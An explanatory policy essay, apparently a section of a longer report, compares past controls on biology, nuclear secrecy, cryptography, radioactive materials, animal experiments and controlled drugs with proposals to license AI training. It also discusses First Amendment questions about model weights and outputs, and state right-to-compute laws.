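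Scientists disagree about the policy, but even supporters of tighter control have doubts about its wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, told journalists in an article republished by Huxiu that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The society has an interest in keeping its members funded, which Lipsitch does not share to the same degree.

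As of December 2026, it is too early to know who is right. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January to form their committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and reviews are in place, so a tuberculosis researcher whose work stopped in mid-2025 could lose more than a year and a half waiting for a decision on whether the project was dangerous.

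There is no direct evidence yet that any of these measures made a pandemic less likely. A laboratory accident on that scale would be so rare that even a decade without one would be weak evidence that the measures worked. The case for the ban therefore depends on estimates of the risk, as the case for pausing AI does. The ban also does not cover privately funded work, which the government says it would need a new law to stop.

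### What carries over to AI

The select agent laws are the closest of the three cases to a training licence, since they apply to companies as well as universities and made registration compulsory before anyone could work. They rely on a list of species, however, and a laboratory can easily tell whether it has anthrax. AI has no such list, and the nearest substitute is a compute threshold. Rules on biology relied on lists for a generation before turning to the traits of the finished organism in 2025, so the experience most relevant to the Sanders-Casar trait ban is less than two years old. The halted tuberculosis projects are a discouraging early sign.

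Pathogens are also physical, but this helps inspectors less than one might expect, because bacteria multiply and files can be copied. A thief needs equipment and skill to grow and spread a pathogen, but can run a model's stolen weights on rented chips the same day. This is a reason to guard the most capable models at least as closely as anthrax, but not to demand the same of a university whose model is already free to download.

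In some respects biology is becoming more like AI. Companies now make DNA to order, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the select agent programme covers whole genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences. The new gain-of-function policy does not restrict purely computational research, even when it designs new organisms, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor such work instead.

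The government controlled recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research through funding. Most of the scientists involved depended on federal grants, so NIH could set conditions without a new law from Congress. The same method would fail for frontier AI because the companies that train the largest models do not depend on research grants. A rule enforced only through grants would restrict universities, which train smaller models, but not the companies.

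Federal money also reduced the effect of the select agent rules. Anthrax research became less efficient but still grew, because the government multiplied the field's budget at the same time. None of the main proposals for licensing AI training would give academics a comparable increase in funding. If a licence doubled the cost of each project and a lab's budget stayed the same, the lab could afford only half as many projects.

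When NIH asked universities to review recombinant DNA research, many could build on the committees they already had for radioactive materials and experiments on people. Few universities today have a committee that could judge an AI training run.

The relaxation of the recombinant DNA rules might be the hardest part to repeat with AI. NIH loosened them within a few years because biologists could show in mice that the feared infections hardly ever happened, and a bacterium that is harmless this year will almost certainly be harmless next year. An AI regulator could test a model trained with 10^25 operations, find it safe and exempt others like it. But the result would be much weaker evidence about the safety of a model trained with ten times as many operations, or of the same model after someone found a better way to post-train it.

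## How nuclear secrecy and cryptography controls affected research, and what free-speech law allows

Rules on dangerous biology mostly limit what scientists may handle and which experiments the government will fund. American nuclear weapons law also limits what people may tell each other, including facts they worked out themselves. Controls on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, later applied to software that academics wanted to publish. People challenged both in court under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, so these cases are the best available guide to how judges might treat an AI licensing law.

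### Secret from the start

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government required it. According to Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the physicist Leo Szilard led colleagues in withholding several papers from 1940 onwards. One reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. Historians disagree about how much that mistake mattered.

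The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy compulsory for a category called restricted data, which now includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when officials declassify it. If a physicist with no government funding writes down a new way to build a bomb, the page is secret immediately, even if no official has marked it, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passes it on with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign country can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

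Nobody seems to have measured how much research this rule prevented, but the history of fusion research provides some evidence. The United States kept its work on magnetic fusion, a possible source of electricity, secret until 1958. When American, British and Soviet scientists then compared results, they found they had been trying similar designs. Secrecy had kept them from learning from each other and had given no country much of a lead. Laser fusion is closer to weapons physics, and parts of it stayed secret until the 1990s. When a private company in Michigan began working on it around 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission made the company stop until they agreed on terms.

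### The Progressive case

In February 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, believed that citizens needed this information to debate nuclear weapons. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

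In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb because he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and build one sooner. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need heavy industry and skilled scientists.

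Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers described past events, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied to them. He also reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a mistaken ruling in its favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

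Supporters of licensing AI training reason much as Judge Warren did, but he had sworn statements from weapons scientists about a bomb that already existed.

The Federation of American Scientists warned the court that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, and suggested settling the matter privately. Warren offered a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer to negotiate the deletions, but the parties did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction.

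The defendants later asked the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction because the article's three key concepts were already public, but Warren refused. In September a small newspaper in Madison printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen containing much of the same information. The government then gave up, and The Progressive published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

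The appeals court dismissed the case as moot, so Warren's ruling binds no other court. The born-secret rule is still law, but no higher court has decided whether it can constitutionally apply to information that a private person worked out alone. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key while others listened. If everyone could do this, the NSA would find it harder to eavesdrop. Banisar argues in *Stopping Science* that the government had tried to limit public cryptography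 since the Second World War to preserve its ability to monitor communications worldwide.

In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the main society of electrical engineers that presenting cryptography research to foreigners might break the law on arms exports. Hellman and two of his students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle, were due to speak at a conference at Cornell that October. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present the students' papers himself, because the university could defend a tenured professor more easily and a long court case could have ruined a student's career. He did so, and the government did not prosecute him.

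Around the same time, George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device he had designed with a public research grant. Officials ordered him not to discuss it, but withdrew the order after he and his university protested.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a law requiring researchers to submit papers before publication. He settled for a voluntary scheme, which a study group of academics, officials and company representatives approved with one dissenting vote. Researchers would send papers to the NSA, which could request changes but not require them. By 1982 the agency had received 25 papers "without mishap", according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

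That is a modest number, and researchers who disliked the scheme could ignore it. But the scheme still involved some pressure. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) noted that Inman, by then at the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* had warned in 1981 that such reviews could poison the atmosphere for basic research.

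Scher's proposals for checking AI research before publication resemble this scheme, but would have legal force. The NSA's experience shows that researchers in a small field can tolerate voluntary review, but it is little evidence of how compulsory review would affect a field that produces thousands of papers a year.

### Export licences for code

The government had more power over software. Its arms export rules classed encryption programs as munitions, alongside missiles and tanks, so sending such a program abroad without a licence was a crime. Posting a program online could count as an export because foreigners could download it. In 1994 the State Department decided that a book containing printed encryption code could be exported freely, but a disk containing the same code needed a licence.

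Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked whether he could publish the code and a paper explaining it, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The appeals court reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence under vague standards, with no firm deadline and no court review.

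The appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they could, the government relaxed its rules, and the case went back to the lower court. That court dismissed it in 2003 after officials said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. Courts can still find the 1999 reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

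Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export the printed chapter of his textbook but needed a licence to export the programs in electronic form. He sued, and in April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though a computer can also run it. The court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and sent the case back because the rules had changed. The holding on source code still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

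The government loosened the rules in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's less strict controls. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export most products with encryption of any strength after a single technical review. Anyone could publish source code online after emailing officials a copy or the web address, and since 2021 standard methods have not required that notice. In the terms used for AI, the government replaced a licensing requirement with a registration requirement, then largely removed that too.

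### What the controls did to research and products

The controls slowed some researchers more than they slowed cryptography as a whole. Academic cryptography grew rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s, with its own journals and conferences. But the rules did not change until long after Bernstein had finished his doctorate and become a professor. Some projects also moved abroad. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Canada, did their cryptographic work outside the United States so that American law would not apply to it. Nobody has counted the programs that American academics decided not to write or publish because of the controls.

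The damage to commercial products is easier to demonstrate. For much of the 1990s, companies could readily export software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and each additional bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 ordinary workstations to try enough of them to break one encrypted message in eight days. The 128-bit keys allowed within the United States had about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. Some companies sold a strong version of their software at home and a weak one abroad, while others sold the weak one to everyone because it was simpler.

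The weak versions remained a danger after the limits ended because websites kept supporting them so that old browsers could connect. In 2015, researchers found ways to trick modern browsers and websites into using them. David Adrian and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that, after about a week of preparation, an attacker could break connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular secure websites. The rule was meant to help American intelligence read foreign messages, but it still left Americans exposed 15 years after its repeal.

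The history of cryptography controls is a limited guide to licensing AI, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, whereas a more capable model may endanger others. The comparison is closer when AI is used for defence. If a licensing requirement kept hospitals and universities from using good models to find flaws in their own software, attackers who ignored the law would benefit.

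### The fundamental research exclusion

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument about whether open science helped the Soviet Union. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) concluded that universities were the source of very little of the technology the Soviet Union obtained, and that openness did more for American security than secrecy would.

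President Reagan largely adopted this view in September 1985 in a directive known as NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it, unless a statute provides otherwise. Export rules similarly exclude technology and software that arise from research and that the researchers intend to publish.

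For example, a university that invents a better training algorithm and plans to publish it can normally discuss it with a Chinese doctoral student without an export licence. But the exclusion has limits that often surprise researchers:

- It covers results, not equipment. The professor may email the paper to a colleague in Beijing but may need a licence to send her an advanced AI chip.
- It does not cover know-how that nobody intends to publish. If a company gives the university confidential chip designs, or a contract lets the sponsor veto publication, the exclusion may not apply.
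- The "deemed export" rule still covers controlled know-how that a university shares with foreign citizens on campus.

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, let graduate students from China and Iran work on an Air Force project to develop drone technology. In 2008 a jury convicted him of breaking the arms export law, and he went to prison.

The exclusion also favours publication, which could be a problem for AI safety. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but not weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. Under a similar rule that also covered less capable models, a university that withheld its weights out of caution might have needed a licence to share them with foreign students, while one that published them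 would not.

NSDD-189 would not exempt a university from a training licence. It is a presidential directive, so a later president can replace it, and it makes an explicit exception for restrictions set by statute. If Congress required a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations, a university would need one even if it planned to publish everything.

### A licence to publish and a licence to run a machine

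American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. English printers needed a licence until 1695, and the drafters of the First Amendment knew that history. A prosecutor who acts after publication has to persuade a jury, while a censor can suppress a book with a single refusal, and the public never learns what it contained.

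Some prior restraints survive. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) mentions a law, then still in force, that prohibits publishing information about diplomatic codes. But a court will rarely approve an order blocking a particular publication unless the government can prove that it would cause grave harm almost immediately.

Courts apply a somewhat easier test to systems that require a permit before people speak. Mark and Scher write that courts have required these systems to have clear standards, decide promptly and allow access to a judge, and have put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. A permit that concerns only the time, place or manner of speech, such as one for a large gathering in a park, may need fewer safeguards.

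Courts are much more willing to uphold regulation of an industrial process that happens to produce speech. A printing plant needs the same pollution permits as a paint factory, even though it cannot print a newspaper without them. Since 1968 the Supreme Court has allowed such laws if they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

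But the government can't avoid First Amendment limits just by regulating the equipment. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press, especially a few large newspapers. An AI company could argue that a licence for training language models does the same. The government would reply that it chose these companies because their systems can do things such as break into computers, and that a threshold of 10^25 operations applies equally to a model of proteins and one that writes political essays.

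### Is training speech?

Only some parts of a training run look like speech. Researchers write the algorithms in code that other people can read, and discuss them in papers, but chips produce the weights, which nobody can read. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. They compare the weights to the plans for a skyscraper's lift shafts, which communicate something to engineers but mainly serve a function.

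Alex Mark did most of the work on this analysis as a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised it. Mark's (2025) summary in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes the analysis as a starting point on a topic outside MIRI's expertise. Some of its details need care. For example, the paper treats the Bernstein appeal as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that normally only a machine reads, but the withdrawn opinion expressly left that question open.

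Developers would have a better free-speech argument about their choice of training data. The Swiss universities behind Apertus deliberately included neglected languages, and the Supreme Court has compared a website's selection of other people's posts to the work of an editor. But a licence that depended only on the number of operations used in training would not restrict developers' choice of data, their papers or their code, so a court would probably treat it as a rule about conduct.

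A licence that depended on what a model writes would be harder to defend. Officials testing whether a model helps people design biological weapons have to judge the content of its answers. Mark and Scher think a court might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think the government could still win, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods of resolving disputes. The Sanders-Casar ban on systems that deceive humans would be difficult to defend as narrow, because people also use models that say false things to write novels and play games.

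If training did count as speech, the Sanders-Casar pause would be vulnerable to a legal challenge because it is open-ended. MIRI's extendable 30-day limit would come closer to the prompt decision that courts require.

### The dispute over what models write

Whether a model's answers count as speech affects how strictly judges would examine limits on making the model. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, much as they protect a corporation's spending on political advertisements. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He also advises the Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation.

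Salib argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no rights. Its developer built it to produce almost any text and did not intend any particular answer. The user did not write the answer either, just as someone who asks a friend a question does not write the friend's reply. If he is right, the government could set safety rules for model outputs without passing strict scrutiny.

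TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI output should be protected even without a human author, because the Supreme Court has held that Americans have a right to receive information, including foreign propaganda. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* quotes the first paper's author, Corbin Barthold, as saying that attacks on AI-generated speech "are attacks on you".

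Salib's argument seems strongest for a general-purpose chatbot and weaker for a small model that a researcher trained to express one point of view. TechFreedom explains why the government should not ban a model for its political opinions, but its argument proves less about training, since a reader's right to read a book does not give the publisher a right to run an unsafe factory. Neither argument settles whether the government may license a training run, because both concern what a finished model writes.

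### Releasing the weights

Publishing weights looks more like speech than training does, because researchers share weights so that others can check and extend their work. But people who download weights normally run them instead of reading them, and the July break-in at Hugging Face showed what capable models can do when run.

In 2001 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that the code of a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order to remove the program from a website, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Under that reasoning, model weights could have some protection as speech, and the government could still restrict a dangerous release.

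Mark and Scher would regard a licence for release as a prior restraint of the permit type, lawful if it had the right safeguards. That reading seems reasonable, though it might not help a university much in practice. Clear standards and a right of appeal help a company with lawyers, but a doctoral student whose funding ends in June cannot wait for an appeals court. If the government also had to justify each refusal, as those safeguards require, the student would be better off than if she had to prove her model safe.

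Any such system would need detailed rules. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, public comment takes 30 to 60 days, and a final review can take up to 90 more. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not including the time officials need to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process so that it can keep up with the technology. But public comment is a university's main chance to point out that a definition would accidentally cover its work.

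### Classifying AI research

A ban on publishing AI methods would be the hardest of these measures to defend. Papers and lectures are speech under any legal theory, and courts have long given academic freedom special respect. Mark and Scher consider classification sound policy, but they accept that enforcing it would mean asking courts for the same kind of order that stopped The Progressive from publishing.

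They suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model, but such a law would be easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for AI. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet been shown to cause destruction of that kind. The cyberattacks of 2026 have made the danger more concrete, but it would still be hard to prove that one paper on training methods would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Secrecy would also achieve less for AI, because a country that learned how a hydrogen bomb works still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, while many developers already have the chips they need to use a better training method.

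The government could avoid part of the free-speech problem by banning certain experiments but letting people write about them, since an experiment is conduct rather than speech. MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict teaching and publishing. Those provisions seem the most likely to fail in an American court, and putting them in a treaty would not protect them, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override the Bill of Rights.

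### State "right to compute" laws

Some states have tried to protect computing by statute. Pluribus News, in *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, traces the movement partly to the earlier campaign for access to cryptography. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first such law, applies to state and local rules, expressly including permits, that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes. It requires these rules to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

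The Act sets a test close to strict scrutiny. It defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples, which are not exhaustive, include preventing fraud and harmful deepfakes. If Montana required a licence for every training run above 10^22 operations, a university could argue that testing the finished models would be enough. A licence that applied only to frontier models might survive if the state could show that testing them after training would be too late.

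Supporters of Montana's Right to Compute Act want more than a procedural safeguard. Schmauch's *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law*, written for Montana's Senate Republicans, quotes the claim that "Computation is speech". No federal appeals court has held that. The Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or pass an exception for AI, although its drafters tried to base the right on the state constitution.

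Barkley and Chinault warn in *Right to Compute Explained* that licences tied to computing thresholds could make it illegal for universities and independent researchers to train advanced models without approval. Both work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for right-to-compute laws. Barkley makes a similar case in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), which notes that a national association of conservative state legislators adopted a model bill in August 2025. In spring 2026, Montana's was still the only such law enacted, and bills were pending in Ohio and South Carolina. New Hampshire's bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

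None of these laws could block a valid federal licensing requirement, because under the US Constitution federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 2005, when it held that federal law could forbid Californians to grow marijuana at home for medical use that their state allowed. Montana's Act covers only state and local government, and it expressly does not preempt federal law. It also protects computing only for lawful purposes, and unlicensed training would no longer be lawful if Congress banned it.

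Montana could still refuse to help, because Congress cannot order state officials to enforce a federal programme. Its refusal might matter if the government tried to find small clusters in homes and university basements, but it would matter much less for training runs above 10^25 operations, which mostly take place in a few very large data centres that federal inspectors could visit themselves.

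## How routine licences for radioactive materials, animals and drugs work for universities

How much a licence hinders a university depends on its terms. University scientists already need permission to use radioactive materials, experiment on animals or study the most tightly controlled drugs. These licences are closer to a licence to train AI than atomic secrecy or export controls are, because officials check that the people and the place are fit for the work and then let it continue.

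### One licence for a whole university

A biologist can follow a molecule through a cell by replacing one of the molecule's atoms with a radioactive version and tracking the radiation. In the United States, she or her university needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, from a state agency that has taken over licensing. A large university, which may have hundreds of people doing such work, can hold a single licence of broad scope instead of applying separately for each project.

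The NRC's *Specific Domestic Licenses of Broad Scope for Byproduct Material* (1968) provides for three types of broad-scope licence. It gives amounts of radioactive material in curies, and one curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.

| Type | Amount allowed | Who may use the material or supervise its use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set in the licence, usually several curies or more | People whom the university's radiation safety committee approves |
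| B | Up to a listed limit for each material | People whom the university's radiological safety officer approves |
| C | Up to a lower limit, usually a hundredth of Type B's | Anyone with a science or engineering degree, or equivalent experience, and at least 40 hours of suitable training |

A laboratory with a Type B or C licence that holds several materials divides the amount of each (q) by its limit (L) and adds up the results, which must not exceed one:

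q₁/L₁ + q₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

Suppose a small college with a Type C licence has 0.5 curies of tritium (limit 1 curie) and 0.004 curies of phosphorus-32 (limit 0.01). It holds 0.5 of the first limit and 0.4 of the second, which add up to 0.9. The college complies, because the total may not exceed 1. If it then buys 0.0002 curies of iodine-125 (limit 0.001), the total rises to 1.1 and it needs a different licence. Limits are much lower for more hazardous materials. A Type B licence allows 100 curies of tritium but only 0.01 of polonium-210, the poison that killed Alexander Litvinenko in 2006.

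Under a Type A licence, the committee includes the safety officer, a representative of management and people experienced in handling radioactive materials. It reviews the facilities, the user's training and the procedures before a new use begins. A professor who wants to try a different isotope can ask a committee on her own campus instead of a federal office. The regulation sets no deadline for the committee, and nobody seems to have collected national data on waiting times. Federal rules exempt non-profit universities from most NRC fees, but state fees vary, and the university has to pay its own safety staff.

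The university needs separate authority for some uses that the committee cannot approve, such as releasing radioactive tracers into the environment or putting them in food or medicines. A university also has to show experience with radioactive materials before it can get a Type A licence, so a newcomer has to start with a narrower one. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would also apply them to reckless ones.

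The effect of radioactive materials licences on research is hard to judge, because no study seems to have compared research before and after they were introduced. Biologists used radioactive tracers as a standard tool for decades under these licences. Laboratories have since replaced many tracers with fluorescent dyes, which are safer and involve less paperwork, so the rules may have hastened the change. Researchers seem to complain much less about the rules for radioactive materials than about drug licences, but this is only weak evidence that those rules do little harm.

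### Research reactors

Most American research and test reactors are at universities or colleges, according to an older backgrounder from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 104(c) of the Atomic Energy Act, in the US Code (2018), directs the NRC to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" needed to protect security, health and safety while permitting "widespread and diverse research and development". Congress reorganised the section in 2024 but kept that wording, according to the code's editorial notes.

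The NRC still licenses each reactor, inspects it periodically and has to approve changes such as an increase in power. Congress had asked for minimal regulation, but the NRC's procedures did not stay light. The agency's own five commissioners had voiced concern about how burdensome licence renewal was, according to an NRC study of the process. The NRC ended fixed licence terms for most research reactors only in January 2025, when a new rule took effect.

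The United States had around 60 university reactors at the peak and has about 25 today. Licensing costs probably contributed to the decline, but so did other factors. Student interest in nuclear engineering fell after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, old reactors needed expensive repairs, and national laboratories offered scientists stronger neutron beams. Cornell and the University of Michigan closed their reactors in the early 2000s largely because they thought the use no longer justified the cost. Comparing the number of reactors before and after a rule change would therefore be a poor way to measure the rule's effect.

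### Three licences for an animal experiment

Britain requires three licences for most experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. A personal licence covers the scientist who performs the procedure, a project licence covers the programme of work, and an establishment licence covers the place. At the end of 2024 there were 13,311 personal licences, 2,315 project licences and 134 licensed establishments, according to the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024*.

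A project licence can last up to five years. The university's ethical review body examines the application first. An inspector from the Home office, the British interior ministry, then weighs the expected benefits against the harm to the animals. The inspector has 40 working days, or 55 for a complex application, and the same time again for each revised version. The Home Office minister Jarvis (2025), in *Animal Experiments*, told Parliament that over four years the average application had gone through 2.55 versions before approval. If inspectors used all 40 days each time, the average application would spend 102 working days with them, or more than 20 weeks. The university's review and the applicant's rewriting would add to that.

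Staffing is probably part of the problem. At the end of 2024, the licensing team had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time inspectors. That year it granted 472 new project licences and 905 amendments, or about 168 decisions per inspector. Applicants also cause some of the delay. The Home Office's *ASRU operational newsletter, April 2025* (2025) reports that more than half of applications arrive without a complete training record, and that answers copied from one section to another slow the assessment.

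The application form is another cause. The NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, reviewed it for the Home Office and interviewed 25 people who work with the system or have a stake in it. Its review, *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), reports that some licences run to several hundred pages. Applicants have to describe their plans in detail that is often either too generic to mean much or too specific to stay accurate as the research develops. The NC3Rs recommends a library of standard steps and a description of what the animals will experience in place of technical detail. It estimates that its changes would shorten a typical application by about a quarter, from 60 pages to 45 in its example.

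The fees are modest. In the year to March 2025, an establishment paid £1,007 plus £329 for each personal licence, so a university with 200 licensed scientists would have paid about £67,000. The fees fund the regulator, and according to the Animals in Science Committee's *Minutes of the 50th Meeting* (2026), officials planned to raise both by 16 per cent in April 2026, partly because falling numbers of licences had reduced fee income. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Fees) Order 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026) went before Parliament in March. The same university would now pay about £77,500.

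Officials almost never refuse a project. Jarvis reported one refusal between the start of 2021 and the start of 2025, and his colleague Hanson (2026), in *Animal Experiments*, reported none from then until the end of April 2026. But inspectors can send an application back until it is acceptable, and the regulator does not count the applicants who give up. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how strict the system is or how much research it prevents.

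The Home Office's *Annual statistics of scientific procedures on living animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) records 2.54 million procedures, the fewest since the present law took effect in the 1980s. The total was about 4.1 million in 2015, under the same law, so licensing alone cannot explain the fall. The law is also meant to reduce the use of animals, so a lower count is partly a success. The Royal Society of Biology mentions changes in funding and scientific priorities as other possible causes.

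The evidence that the system harms research is mostly opinion. The Physiological Society (2022) argued that the poor fit between grants and animal licences causes delay and waste, and drives research to countries with lower standards. Scientists surveyed for the British Neuroscience Association's *Under Pressure* reported inconsistent requirements and bureaucratic delays. Both organisations represent people who would benefit from lighter rules but who also know the system best.

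Enforcement seems less likely to frighten researchers away. The Home Office confirmed 146 breaches in 2024, 69 per cent of which the establishments had reported themselves. Three-quarters of the cases led only to advice from an inspector. Scientists have more reason to report a mistake under such a system than if they might go to prison for it.

### Drugs in the strictest schedule

The United States and Britain sort controlled drugs into five schedules and put the strictest controls on the first. In the United States, Schedule I is for drugs that the government considers open to abuse and without an accepted medical use. LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, have been in it since the early 1970s.

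An American scientist who studies controlled drugs registers with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which charges about $300 a year. For Schedule I drugs, she has traditionally also had to submit a protocol for each study, which health officials check for scientific merit. American cannabis researchers could have every necessary approval and still be unable to get the kind of cannabis that patients were using, because from 1968 until 2021 the University of Mississippi was their only legal source.

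In July 2025 Congress passed a law that made registration easier for some researchers. Its main purpose was to keep fentanyl-related substances permanently in Schedule I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*. The faster procedure covers studies that certain federal departments conduct or fund, and drug trials that the Food and Drug Administration allows to proceed. Under Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 26*, a scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research can begin such a study 30 days after sending a notice. The DEA has 45 days to register a new applicant or begin proceedings to refuse, according to BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026). The scientist must also show that she has any permission her state requires.

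A registered researcher's colleagues at the same institution no longer need their own registrations, unless the DEA objects within 30 days of being notified about them. Registered researchers may also make small quantities of a drug without a separate manufacturing registration, according to Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025), but they must still describe the work beforehand in a notice or a research protocol. A registered scientist whose research material moves into Schedule I while she is studying it can continue if she applies within 90 days. Under the earlier rules, she might have had to stop and wait.

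These improvements may still be largely unimplemented. Students for Sensible Drug Policy, a campaign group, said in *One year after the HALT Fentanyl Act, scientists are still waiting* that the government had not published the rules needed to carry them out and that the Attorney General had missed a legal deadline. It is therefore too early to look for any effect on research.

In Britain, university research departments can generally possess drugs in Schedules 2 to 5 without a licence, but any work with a Schedule 1 drug requires one from the Home Office. A first licence has cost about £3,000 and often takes months. In its guidance *Misuse of Drugs Act*, the University of Edinburgh tells each of its schools to apply individually, so one university may need several licences.

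### Did drug licences slow research?

*Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation* (Nutt, King and Nichols, 2013), the best-known statement of the case, argues that controls make research on these drugs "difficult and in many cases almost impossible". It presents the argument of experts with direct experience and does not measure the effect of the controls. David Nutt, a psychiatrist at Imperial College London, had chaired the government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) until a minister dismissed him in 2009 for criticising drug policy. *Illegal Drugs Laws* (Nutt, 2015) goes further, calling the United Nations drug conventions perhaps the greatest restriction ever placed on medical and life sciences research.

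Scientists published roughly a thousand papers on treatment with psychedelics in the 1950s and 1960s. Research on people nearly stopped for two decades after governments banned the drugs around 1970, which seems to support him, but the decline began before the bans. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, which was hard to do for a therapy that combined a drug with long conversations. Sandoz, the company that made LSD, stopped supplying it to most researchers in 1965.

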